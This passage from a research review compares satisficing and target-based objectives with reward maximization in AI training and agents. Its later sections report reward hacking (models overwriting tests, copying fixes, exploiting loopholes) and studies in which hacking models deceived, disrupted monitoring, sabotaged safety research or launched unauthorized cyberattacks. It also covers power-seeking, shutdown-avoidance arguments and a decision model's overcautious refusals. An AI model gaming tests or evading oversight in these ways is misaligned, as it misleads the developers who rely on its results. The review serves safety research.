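They prove that with this change the last policy approaches the best one that meets the thresholds, provided the algorithm can adjust the probability of every response directly. For a neural network, they prove only that the policy gets within some distance of the best one, which depends on estimation errors and on which policies the network can represent. They also assume that some policy exceeds every threshold by a margin, which rules out targets that a reward must match exactly, as in ξ-PPO. The method makes it easier to hold a reward at or above a threshold, but developers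 still have to choose the threshold.

### Minimum levels at decoding time

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) also draws on Simon. It argues that people often maximize the goal they care about most and want the others only to be good enough. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above minimum levels. It does this at decoding time, when the model chooses each token, and leaves the weights unchanged, so users can change a threshold without retraining the model.

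To see whether a threshold for harmlessness made sense, the researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model write 20 responses to each prompt in a safety dataset. A reward model gave the responses scores between −36 and 0, and GPT-4 judged whether each one was harmless. The share of harmless responses rose with the score and was more than 90% above −12. The researchers concluded that there was little need to raise the score beyond −12.

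This approach takes much less computation than the ten training runs of Moskovitz and colleagues, but it still relies on an outside judge. It also tests the reward model only on responses that a language model generated without optimization for a higher score. When a method selects for higher scores, responses above −12 may be harmful more often than in the original sample, where up to a tenth of them were.

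For each new token, SITAlign considers ten candidates. It estimates how each would affect the rewards by having a model complete the response and scoring the result. It then multiplies each candidate's original probability by an exponential factor that includes a weight for each reward, as in KL-regularized training. If harmlessness is already above its minimum, its weight is zero, and only helpfulness affects the choice.

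Suppose two tokens are equally likely at first. The first leads to responses with an average helpfulness of 2 and harmlessness of −20, and the second to averages of 1 and −8. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and harmlessness a weight of 0, the first token's probability rises to 73%, and the average harmlessness is about −16.8. Raising the weight on harmlessness to 0.14 lowers the first token's probability to 33% and raises the average harmlessness to the minimum of −12. Because the minimum applies to an average, the model still has a one-in-three chance of choosing the first token, whose responses average −20. SITAlign also approximates the weights, since calculating them exactly for every token would take too long, so it may miss the minimum slightly.

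The researchers compared SITAlign with multi-objective decoding, which maximizes a weighted sum of the rewards. In GPT-4's ratings, SITAlign's responses matched or beat the baseline's on helpfulness more often, by 22.3 percentage points, but multi-objective decoding did better on harmlessness. On a second task, which required a minimum level of humor, SITAlign led on helpfulness by about 10 points.

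These gains do not show that thresholds are better than weights in general, because a weighted sum that favored helpfulness more strongly might also have produced more helpful and less harmless responses. Raising SITAlign's own threshold revealed the same trade-off. Responses became more harmless and less helpful, although the improvement in harmlessness eventually leveled off.

SITAlign satisfices only on the secondary rewards. It still maximizes the main one, restrained only by a KL penalty, so it could still exploit a flaw in the helpfulness score. The paper leaves to future work whether satisficing reduces overoptimization.

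### Selten's rules in a decision model

*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) follows Selten's theory more closely. Its experiments test whether explicit aspiration levels help a model follow an operator's priorities. The model, Bartleby-1.2, has 0.6 billion parameters. It chooses among actions that another AI agent proposes and writes no text itself. The experiments do not test overoptimization, because the model learned from labeled decisions instead of maximizing a reward. Four of the five authors work for Evercursion, the company that made the model.

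A learned component first scores each action from 0 to 4 on four goals: system integrity, authorization, auditability and efficiency. The operator supplies a table that gives each goal an aspiration level and a floor below which its score must never fall. The table also ranks the goals by urgency and specifies which goal's aspiration level to lower first. If no action meets all the aspiration levels, the model lowers that one, then others if necessary. If every action scores below at least one floor, the model refuses them all. Selten's original theory has no such floors, so its decision maker could keep lowering the levels until even a disastrous action was acceptable.

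In one case, a database has failed, and the agent proposes either deleting all its files or cracking the administrator's password. The thresholds for integrity and authorization are both 3. Deleting the files scores 0 on integrity and cracking the password scores 0 on authorization, so the model rejects both. In another case, a security certificate has expired. The only safe fix is slow, so the model lowers the efficiency threshold from 3 to 2 and chooses that fix.

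Hegelich and colleagues compared Bartleby-1.2 with two simpler models that had the same starting weights, training data and number of training steps. Both simpler models had an extra option to refuse, but only one received the operator's table, as text in its prompt.

| Test | Refusal option only | Table in the prompt | Bartleby-1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses when every action is destructive (80 cases) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
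| Chooses the one safe action (80 cases) | 87.5% | 85.0% | 71.3% |
| Right before and after a change in priorities (48 pairs) | 0% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| Right before and after a change in floors (48 pairs) | 0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| All of the above (352 decisions) | 67.3% | 78.1% | 83.0% |
| Separate test set (200 decisions) | 58.0% | 85.5% | 81.5% |

An ordinary refusal option was enough to avoid the destructive actions, so Selten's theory wasn't needed for that result. Knowing the operator's table mattered when the priorities or floors changed, but the model could learn much of this from a prompt. Bartleby-1.2 did better on the larger set and slightly worse on the separate one, which the researchers had fixed before training. Its score on the separate set was only 51.5% until they corrected an error in how the software ordered the goals.

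The floors also made the model overcautious. In the second test, it refused to act in 28.8% of cases even though a safe action was available. On a set of easy moral choices, it picked the better action 38% of the time, compared with 94% for the model that had only a refusal option. Small scoring errors explain many of these refusals. If the model scores a safe action 2.7 on a goal with a floor of 3, it rejects the action regardless of its other scores.

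Errors in the other direction let dangerous actions through. The 48 pairs in the test of changing floors came from only four types of scenario. Bartleby-1.2 got every pair right in two types and every pair wrong in the other two. In one of the failures, an agent proposed uploading private data from live user sessions. The model gave this action 3.95 out of 4 for system integrity, well above the floor of 3.

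## Agents that aim for a target over many steps

An agent that plans a trip or repairs a program takes many actions before anyone can judge the result. If a target applies to the whole task, the agent has to work out after every action how much reward to aim for in the remaining steps. Dima and colleagues give an algorithm for this, which is exact if the agent knows how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

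Their work belongs to SatisfIA, a project of about 15 volunteers that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. Its members state goals as acceptable ranges for observable quantities. In one example, a climate-managing system's goal is to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering the world's GDP. They distinguish this approach from satisficing, which still assumes that more of some score is always better. That assumption fails for a household that needs about 21 apples a week, because 60 apples would be worse.

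### Passing the target along

In the simplest case there is one measure, such as the number of apples bought. Each action changes it by some amount, and the agent aims for an expected total equal to the target. Before acting, it computes the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach from every situation, or state. It works backward from the end of the task, where there is nothing left to add. The lowest expected total after taking action a in state s is

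lowest(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [ change in the measure + lowest(s′) ]

The state's lowest total is the smallest of these values over the available actions. The highest totals are calculated the same way, using the largest value instead of the smallest. The agent can reach any target between the state's lowest and highest totals.

To choose an action, the agent compares the target with each action's feasible range. If the range contains the target, the agent assigns that target to the action. Otherwise, it assigns the nearest end of the range. The agent can then take an action with the original target, or randomize between one with a lower target and one with a higher target. For example, if the target is 4 and the only two actions yield 3 and 6, the agent chooses the first two-thirds of the time, for an average of 4.

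The next state has a feasible range of its own, so the agent has to adjust the target again. Suppose the target is 4, and an action leads with equal chance to state A, from which 0 to 10 is feasible, or state B, from which 2 to 6 is. The action itself does not change the measure. Its feasible range runs from (0 + 2)/2 = 1 to (10 + 6)/2 = 8, and the target lies 3/7 of the way up. The agent therefore aims for the point 3/7 of the way up the range of whichever state it reaches:

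state A: 0 + 3/7 × 10 ≈ 4.29

state B: 2 + 3/7 × 4 ≈ 3.71

These average 4. The agent could also have kept a target of 4 in both states, but keeping the same target in both fails when the target is 7. State B allows at most 6, so the average would be only 6.5. Rescaling gives targets of about 8.57 and 5.43, which average 7.

Each step preserves the average, so the expected total for the whole task equals the original target. This guarantee requires an accurate model of the environment, a target that is feasible at the start, and a task with finitely many states, none of which the agent visits twice.

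Subtracting each reward from the target, as users of a Decision Transformer do, carries no such guarantee. Suppose the target is 10 and the first action gives a reward of 15 or 1 with equal probability. If the reward is 15, the task ends. If it is 1, the agent can collect up to 9 more. An agent that subtracts collects all 9, so it ends with 15 or 10, an average of 12.5. An agent that rescales collects only 4 more after a reward of 1, so it ends with 15 or 5, an average of 10.

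Many people would prefer the agent that subtracts, because it gets exactly 10 whenever it can. The other agent, which targets the expected total, gives up 5 units to offset good luck that it did not have. Its target suits weekly shopping, where surpluses and shortfalls cancel out over the months, better than a one-time task.

### Several measures at once

A task can involve several measures, such as the money spent and the fruit bought on a shopping trip, so Dima and colleagues let the user specify a set of acceptable combinations. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its points. A measure can also be the probability of an event. For example, a user could require at least a 95% probability that an agent finishes a task and at most a 0.1% probability that it leaks private data.

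The exact set of feasible combinations can have a complicated shape, so the algorithm works with a simpler shape inside it. For two measures, it finds three reference policies whose expected totals form a triangle around an acceptable point. The same three policies also form a triangle in every later state. The agent moves its acceptable set to the corresponding position in the next state's triangle and shrinks the set if it does not fit. Computing time grows linearly with the number of possible transitions between states and only polynomially with the number of measures.

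At each step, the agent can pick a preferred action for any reason, including safety. If that action would push the expected totals out of the acceptable set, the agent randomizes between it and counteracting actions. Suppose any expected total from 3 to 5 is acceptable, the preferred action can deliver 6 to 9, and a counteracting action can deliver 0 to 2. If the agent keeps the target ranges for later steps as wide as the original, at 6 to 8 and 0 to 2, it can take the preferred action half the time. If it narrows them to single values, 6 and 2, it can take the preferred action 75% of the time, because 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5. Narrowing the ranges leaves the agent less freedom in later steps.

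### What a target leaves open

As with single responses, very different policies can meet the same target. Suppose a household asks for an average of 2.5 apples a day, and the market sells them in packs of three. The agent can walk to the market and always arrive, or take a bus that gets there in time on two days out of three. One policy is to stay at home one day in six and otherwise walk and buy one pack. Another is to take the bus every day and, when the agent arrives in time, buy one pack 75% of the time and two packs 25% of the time. Both policies average 2.5 apples a day.

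The choice hardly matters in this example, but a system with a target for the average global temperature could meet it by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The target allows this gamble, so the rule for choosing among the policies that meet the target must exclude it.

Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for that rule. One is low variance of the total, which would count against the climate gamble. Another is the KL divergence from a default policy, which an agent might learn by observing people. A third, the disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state, whether on purpose or through a malfunction. When the effect of every action is certain, the disordering potential equals the logarithm of the number of action sequences still open. It is log 2¹⁰, or about 6.9, for an agent with ten yes-or-no choices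 left, and falls to zero when only one sequence remains.

Favoring actions that leave few possible futures discourages an agent from gathering options it does not need. However, irreversibly destroying something may also leave few possible futures, so this criterion is not enough on its own.

The paper advises against minimizing such criteria, because that would bring back the extreme choices the approach is meant to avoid. Instead, the agent adds up an action's weighted scores on the criteria and chooses that action with a probability proportional to exp(−k × sum), where k sets how strongly the criteria affect the choice. With k = 1, an action with a sum of 1 is about 7.4 times as likely as one with a sum of 3. The remaining randomness is a safeguard, much as in a quantilizer. The paper's numerical experiments concern computing effort, so it is still unknown how much safer these criteria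 make an agent.

### Learning the values from experience

Before the project turned to planning, Clément Dumas, an intern supervised by Heitzig, tried in 2023 to build targets into Q-learning. In this method, an agent uses experience to learn an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow an action, and it normally takes the action with the highest estimate.

Dumas first had the agent aim, at every step, for a value a fixed fraction λ of the way from the lowest estimate to the highest. With λ = 1, this is ordinary maximization. Below 1, λ is a poor predictor of the total the agent will get. Suppose the agent reaches a good state with probability λ and collects 20λ there on average. Its expected total is then 20λ², so λ = 0.5 yields 5 instead of 10, which is half the maximum of 20.

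Dumas then tried rescaling the target at each step, as in the planning algorithm. The results were promising in bandit problems but weak in harder settings, such as a boat-racing game and a grid-crossing task. Rescaling needs value estimates of the right size, not just the right ranking of the best action, which is enough for a maximizer. Early in training the estimates were too low, so the target seemed out of reach and the agent took the highest-valued action regardless of its target. Simple subtraction was more stable because an agent that had collected too much reward could still stop.

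Training two separate policies to supply the ends of the feasible range helped. With a million training steps, rescaling then did about as well as subtraction in the boat race and the bandit problem, but results on the grid remained poor. The team switched to planning with a known model so that it could study the decision rule separately from the difficulties of learning. According to Dima and colleagues, preliminary experiments with a single measure suggest that learning can work.

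### Maximizers, power and conflict

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has objected that a satisficer might build a maximizer. This is a serious problem for an agent that aims for at least 21 apples. An agent that aims for exactly 21 on average has some protection, because a machine that gathers a million apples would overshoot. But the agent could still build that machine with a probability of 21 in a million and otherwise do nothing, which would make its average exactly 21. It could also build a machine that maximizes something else, such as accuracy in hitting the target. Heitzig's team has considered a rule against causing other agents to maximize but left it outside the project's scope.

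The algorithm also gives a powerful agent no reason to go to extreme lengths to make sure it has exactly 21 apples. The goal concerns only the average, so once a policy has the right average, more certainty doesn't bring it closer to the goal. The agent would have a reason to go to such lengths if a designer told it to make the variance as small as possible.

Alexander Turner, another safety researcher, argued that satisficers tend to seek power for much the same reason as maximizers: keeping their options open lets them reach more outcomes. Suppose an agent can reach one outcome by shutting down and any of three others by staying on, and it picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. Averaged over every way of assigning values to the four outcomes, it is equally likely to pick each one, so it stays on 75% of the time, as often as a maximizer would.

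One reply is that designers do not assign values at random and can choose targets that an agent can meet without much power. In the planning algorithm, an agent with a target of 4 is no better off with a feasible range of 0 to 100 than with one of 3 to 5, provided its model is perfect. If its predictions may be wrong, a wider range makes it less likely to miss the target. A criterion such as the disordering potential can counteract this incentive, but then the safety comes from the criterion, and the target only leaves the agent free to apply it.

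Even a modest target can bring an agent into conflict with people. An agent responsible for limiting warming to two degrees would need great influence over energy and industry, and people who wanted to burn more fuel or switch the agent off would be obstacles to meeting the target. The influence an agent needs depends on how hard the target is to reach, not on how large the number is. Designers can add limits on other quantities, as SatisfIA does with GDP, but these limits protect only what the designers thought to include.

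### Whether language-model agents stop at enough

Users can also tell a language model in its prompt what result is good enough. In *SimulCost*, Cao, Lai and colleagues (2026) had five models choose settings for physics simulations, in which a finer grid usually gives a more accurate result but takes far more computation. In one version, a model had up to ten attempts, and after each one it learned the error, whether the result met the required accuracy, and the total computation used so far.

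In one fluid simulation, the model's first attempt, a grid resolution of 20, met the requirement. The model went on to try 40, 80, 160 and 320, which also passed, and then 640, which failed. By then it had used about 15,000 times as much computation in total as the first attempt. The error was smallest at a resolution of 80 and grew at higher resolutions.

Experts who studied the logs identified this kind of continued search as one of five recurring failures. One log is not enough to tell how common it is, and the prompt wording may have encouraged it, because the task in the benchmark's sample prompts is to find the "optimal parameter" as well as to keep the total cost low. Models also stopped too soon. In a heat simulation, one model accepted an error of zero even though the setting was so loose that the solver had run for only one iteration.

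When the models had only one attempt, their successful answers used about two to six times as much computation as the reference solutions. Cao and colleagues also describe models that choose needlessly fine settings to be safe, especially on easy problems. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort made no significant overall difference. GPT-5, from August 2025, was the newest model in the main comparison, so current models may behave differently.

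In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models could hold a quantity at a set point while random changes pushed it up and down, which is closer to an aspiration. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, ten times each for 100 steps. The task needs no elaborate planning, since a model should simply add 3 when the quantity is 3 units too low. Both models largely succeeded with one quantity but often failed with two, even though the quantities did not affect each other.

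These failures usually followed a period of correct behavior. In one run, GPT-4o mini began adding 10 units of the second quantity, then 15, 20 and 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time, and the quantity was almost 11,000 units above its set point. In the published steps from that stretch, the other quantity stayed within about ten units of its set point. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that in other runs the models stopped correcting the random drift in one quantity, and once in both.

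Another task had no set points. The models divided up to ten units per step between two goods, each with diminishing returns, so a balanced division was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put everything into the first good and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. A hint about balance improved performance, though GPT-4o mini drifted to a single good in one run even with the hint.

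Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimizer and suggest that the models may revert to unlimited maximization. This is doubtful for the set-point task, because after every step the model was shown a reward that was highest at the set point and fell on either side. An agent that maximized reward would have stopped adding at the set point. A sequence such as 315, 320, 325 looks more like a pattern being continued, and the researchers list as another possible cause that the model imitates its own recent actions. Hiding the earlier actions and showing only the current levels would help separate the two explanations. Some runs succeeded to the end, and the paper presents selected examples of failure instead of total scores, so it does not establish how often either model fails.

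### From a planner to a language model

A language model writing a single response fits the planning theory well. Each token has a deterministic effect on the text, the text never returns to an earlier state, and a length limit makes the number of states finite. But a model with 100,000 possible tokens can write 10⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens, which is too many to go through one by one to compute the feasible ranges. Once the model uses tools or talks with people, the probabilities of the outcomes are also unknown.

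Developers could estimate the ranges by training, but to find the top of a range they would have to train a policy to maximize the measure. If the measure is a proxy reward, that policy will probably exploit the proxy's flaws, and the exploit affects the agent's targets even if the agent never uses it. Suppose a reward hack raises the top of state A's range from 10 to 100. The agent's target then rises from 4.29 to 5.77 in state A and falls from 3.71 to 2.23 in state B. The targets still average 4, but the agent aims much lower in state B because of a hack that is possible only in state A.

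Developers could set the ends of the range using two moderate reference policies, such as the base policy and a lightly trained one, instead of the true extremes. The guarantee would then cover only targets between the two policies' expected totals.

A more basic difference is that in the planning theory, designers write the decision rule themselves and can prove what it does. Heitzig's team treats this as a requirement, which rules out an agent made of one large neural network that learns how to decide through training. Reward training with a cap or an average target changes which responses are likely, but doesn't give the model an explicit record of how much of a target remains, or a rule for revising that record after good or bad luck. The model might learn to keep track, but the runs in which the two BioBlue models lost their set points show that correct behavior early in a task does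 not guarantee it later.

Developers could instead leave the target to a separate program. A language model would propose actions and predict their effects, and the program would compute the feasible ranges, choose an action and pass the adjusted target to the next step. Bartleby-1.2 similarly chooses among another agent's proposals, but it does not carry a target from one step to the next. The guarantee would depend on the accuracy of the predictions. If the language model predicted that an action would work 90% of the time when it worked only 60%, the agent would miss its target on average, even if the program made no mistakes.

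## Why a target can still be met by cheating

A reward target protects only against hacks that score higher than honest work. Much current training uses a reward with just two values, so a successful hack scores the same as an honest success. *RefineRL* (2026) describes this pass-or-fail reward as standard in reinforcement learning for code. Passing the tests is already the target there, but models still learn to pass by overwriting the tests, looking up the solution or handling only the cases that the tests cover.

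Developers can also set a pass/fail target for a quantity that has no natural limit, such as speed. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build on their own earlier code, some steps ask the agent to make a library faster. The reward is 1 if the outputs are correct and the speedup exceeds a reference solution's, and 0 otherwise. An agent gains nothing extra by faking an enormous speedup, but it could still earn the full reward by faking one slightly larger than the reference's.

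### Errors at extreme and ordinary scores

A reward error can give a bad response a higher score than good responses get (an extreme-score error) or a score that a good response could also get (an ordinary-score error). In the earlier four-response example, the hack scored 5 and the good response 2, so a target of 2 removed the hack's advantage. If the hack had also scored 2, the original reward, a capped reward and a squared-distance reward would all have ranked the two responses equally, so the target would have made no difference to the choice between them.

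A pass is the highest score under a pass-or-fail reward, so a false pass scores no higher than an honest one. If the model can't solve a problem honestly, a false pass is the only way to reach the target.

### When the exploit passes more often

Suppose a coding model's honest attempts at hard problems pass the tests 10% of the time, while an exploit, such as overwriting the tests, passes 90% of the time. At first the model tries the exploit on 1% of problems and attempts the rest honestly. Developers keep the responses that pass, train the model to imitate them, and repeat the process with new problems, so the model can learn which approach to use but cannot memorize answers.

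Out of 1,000 responses in the first round, 99 honest attempts and 9 exploits pass, so the exploit's share rises from 1% to about 8%. Each round multiplies the exploit's odds by 9, the ratio of its pass rate to that of honest attempts (0.9/0.1). Its share reaches 45% after the second round and 88% after the third. By then the overall pass rate has risen from 11% to 80%, while the share of problems the model solves honestly has fallen from 10% to about 1%.

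Capping the reward cannot prevent training from favoring the exploit, because a cap of 1 changes nothing and a cap of 0.5 halves the reward for both approaches. A target for the average pass rate would stop the shift toward the exploit partway. If the exploit passes 90% of the time and honest attempts pass 10% of the time, training with a target of 50% would stop once the model used the exploit half the time, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Real training also improves honest attempts, but it favors them over the exploit only once they pass more than 90% of the time.

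In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition for GRPO. They subtract the chance that a wrong answer passes the checker from the chance that a right one does. If the difference is positive, wrong answers disappear and the checker's errors only slow training. If it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. They added artificial errors to the reward while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, and its accuracy rose or fell as the condition predicts. The same mathematics applies to the two approaches here, where the difference is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

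### Lowering the pass mark

Developers might make the target easier so that honest attempts can reach it. Suppose a program now needs to pass only 80% of the tests. Any exploit that passed all of them also passes 80%, so the exploit still succeeds at least 90% of the time. For training to favor honesty, honest attempts must reach the lower mark more often than the exploit does, which means going from 10% to more than 90%:

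| Tests required | Honest attempts that succeed | Exploits that succeed | Exploit's odds multiply each round by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| 80% | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| 80% | 95% | 90% | 0.95 |

In the second row, the lower mark makes honest attempts succeed six times as often, but the exploit still becomes the more common approach, after 12 rounds instead of three.

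A lower target can also make cheating easier, since a program that hard-codes the most common cases may pass 80% of the tests but not all of them. If lowering the target raises the exploit's success rate to 97%, honest attempts have to succeed more than 97% of the time to do better. The lower target also gives full credit to honest programs that fail one test in five.

*Agnostics* (2025) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to program in Lua, usually with a reward of 1 for passing every test. In two further runs, the model also received 0.2 for a program that gave a wrong answer but finished without an error. It fully solved 24.8% of new problems under the usual reward, but only 13.3% and 15.6% with partial credit. The model often wrote a "draft" that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

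A model that has barely learned the language can earn more reward by printing "0" than by making an honest attempt. If its attempts pass 10% of the time, give a wrong answer 30% of the time and otherwise crash, they earn 0.16 on average, while printing "0" always earns 0.2.

Some developers have set strict reward criteria for this reason. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, the DeepCoder team rewarded only programs that passed all sampled tests, partly to keep the model from printing memorized answers. *RefineRL* squares the share of tests a program passes before its first failure, so passing 80% earns a reward of 0.64. Both rules favor complete solutions over partial ones, but an exploit that passes every test still earns full reward.

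### Hacks that score the same as honest work

The experiment in *Steering RL Training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, closely resembles the two-approach example and shows an ordinary-score error. A 4-billion-parameter model solved programming problems in a setup that let its answer replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers. After 200 steps of GRPO, about 79% of its answers passed only because they replaced the tests, and another 14% replaced the tests but also had a correct solution. In some runs these correct answers later became rarer, which makes sense because correctness adds no reward once the tests are replaced.

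Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found a similar collapse in mathematics. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 math problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. The true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. This too is an ordinary-score error, because an answer from the loophole earned the same reward as one the model had worked out.

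Here the average reward was a warning sign, because a model that can honestly solve about half the problems should not average 0.9. Stopping at an average of 0.5 might have limited the damage. But developers would have needed to know the honest success rate in advance, and the model could have reached 0.5 partly through the loophole.

Deng and colleagues propose a remedy that does not change the reward. They first train briefly on clean examples and find the main directions in which the model's weights change. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. After two passes through the data, the true reward was between 0.51 and 0.53. The most restrictive version avoided the loophole for 400 steps, and the looser versions for about 200. The paper is a preliminary study of one small model, and the method needs clean examples.

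In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used text versions of simple grid worlds in which the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers want. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, but it earns visible reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained with GRPO, learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. For the two largest, the visible reward settled at about 22 and the hidden reward near zero.

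The paper's estimate of the highest possible visible reward, about 50, is based on the original version of the environment. But a much larger model that completed laps without this training earned a visible reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. Laps and the loop therefore seem to earn almost the same visible reward, which makes this an ordinary-score error and leaves hardly any room to set a target between them. If laps can earn 50, the models failed to find the better policy, and a target of 22 would have given them no incentive to find it.

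Another of these environments, Absent Supervisor, has a shortcut through a tile that carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present. The 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 40 but a hidden reward of about 25. This is a mild case of the extreme-score error, because the shortcut scores higher than the safe path. If the reward were capped at the safe path's score, the agent would no longer have a reason to prefer the shortcut, but it would have no reason to avoid it either. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the model's use of the shortcut but did not prevent it.

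### Cheating on real software tasks

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a coding model on tasks from GitHub and rewarded it for passing tests. Averaged over three benchmarks, about 69% of the model's attempts passed. Clean passes made up 40.2% of attempts, and another 28.6% passed after the model did something a monitor flagged as a likely hack, such as looking up the published fix.

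The team then trained with a penalty whenever the monitor detected such behavior in the full record of an attempt. Clean passes rose to 60.5%, and hacked passes fell to 0.6%. The total pass rate dropped by about 8 points, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have chosen the worse model. A copied fix earns the same reward as an honest one, so this kind of cheating doesn't produce an unusually high score.

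In the team's records of an earlier model, attempts that retrieved the solution passed 72% of the time and attempts that tampered with the test machinery passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. By the condition above, training should encourage retrieval and discourage tampering. The comparison is rough, because the model may tamper mainly on problems it is already failing.

Another hack in the same paper is closer to an extreme-score error. When a judge model graded web pages from their code and screenshots, the trained model wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. A ceiling on the score could have stopped this once pages of normal length reached it, but would not have been enough if padding could also lift a bad page that high. The Qwen Team instead had a program click through each page and graded what happened, which kept the code length stable.

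Models also cheat outside training. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, cites an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. The auditing model judged that Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving it in 63% of the successful attempts. Retrieved and original solutions pass the same tests, so this kind of cheating can also produce an ordinary score. Studies disagree about whether more capable models hack more often.

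### When false passes do not spread

Errors in an ordinary score do not always come to dominate training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 basic Python tasks. One version of each model was rewarded using about three tests per task, and the other using about a hundred additional tests. For the main model, the smaller set of tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and 47.6% of the false passes came from code with real bugs. Yet the two versions ended only 0.2 points apart on new tasks, and the rate of false passes did not grow over 400 training steps.

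The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. This probably explains why the result differed from those of the other experiments. Each set of weak tests let through particular mistakes on a particular task, so the model had no general exploit to adopt. Zhang claims this result only for small models and short runs.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model was slow to learn to hack during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on examples of exploits, that model and a 20-billion-parameter one each found about 35% of new kinds of exploit when told to look for them. Without that instruction, the 20-billion-parameter model still exploited about 25% of cases, while the 32-billion-parameter model exploited fewer than 5%. A model that is able to cheat may therefore rarely do so, and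 training then has few successful cheats to reinforce.

### Wider effects on behavior

Reward hacking can also lead to misbehavior beyond the task. Rogero summarizes a November 2025 paper in which Anthropic studied reward hacking in production training. Learning to hack made models much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. It worked better to leave the reward unchanged and tell the model in its training prompt that hacking was acceptable.

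In a separate experiment, Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 production environments they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model then carried out unauthorized cyberattacks to get an answer key, which it had never done before this training. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. When there was no clear grader, it appeared aligned, so ordinary evaluations could easily miss the problem.

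Wherever the graders in these two studies returned pass or fail, the hacks received an ordinary passing score they hadn't earned, so a cap would not have changed the reward for cheating. It could only have reduced the incentive to raise the reward beyond a pass, for instance by tampering with the number itself.

### What stopping early costs

If the reward is accurate, every increase is a real gain. For example, a computer proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. Suppose a model can prove 60% of the theorems in a collection, and more training would raise this to 75%. A developer who stopped training at an average target of 60% would lose 15 valid proofs per 100 theorems without avoiding any errors.

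With pass-or-fail rewards, a target for each response sacrifices no real gains, since a proof cannot be more than valid, but it also offers no protection against cheating. A target for the average can sacrifice real gains. With a graded reward, both kinds of target do. If the target in a speed task matches a reference solution that makes a library three times as fast, an agent that could make it ten times as fast has no reason to do so.

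No one seems to have directly measured how much achievable reward is lost by training a language model to a target instead of maximizing reward. The experiment by Deng and colleagues gives a rough idea for one flawed reward. Ordinary training peaked at a true reward of 0.505, and the best of their runs peaked at 0.541. Stopping at the ordinary peak would have given up about 0.04 of achievable reward but avoided the later fall to zero.

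A reward based on formal checking can still be inaccurate. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and gave partial credit for code that compiled but failed verification. The model quickly learned to raise this reward, but according to the paper, a higher reward does not by itself show that the model got better at writing verified programs. Passing verification was still reliable evidence that the code met its specification.

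### Maximizing a better reward

These results support the rival proposal of fixing the reward and continuing to maximize it. The monitor in *The Verification Horizon* raised clean passes by 20 points, which no cap on the test result could have done. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends looking for faults before training by feeding a checker many unusual answers and comparing strict and permissive versions. In its experiments with mathematics, tool use and code, optimizing against checkers with realistic bugs produced high reward but low correctness. However, better checkers do not always produce a better model. Zhang's stricter tests removed the false reward but hardly improved performance on new tasks.

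No reward for open-ended work is as accurate as a proof checker. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, observes that checkable rewards are hard to game when the check is the same as the goal, but that a program mostly cannot check whether an answer is helpful. The Qwen Team argues that people often cannot state all their requirements until they see a result that violates one. It had to keep updating its monitor to detect new shortcuts as training went on, and it concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model becomes more capable.

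This reply is a strong argument against hoping for a perfect reward, but it supports using a target only against errors that produce extreme scores. A target can remove the advantage of a hack that developers have never seen, if the hack scores higher than honest work. When an error gives cheating an ordinary score, developers have to improve the check, keep the model from finding the exploit, or make honest work succeed more often.

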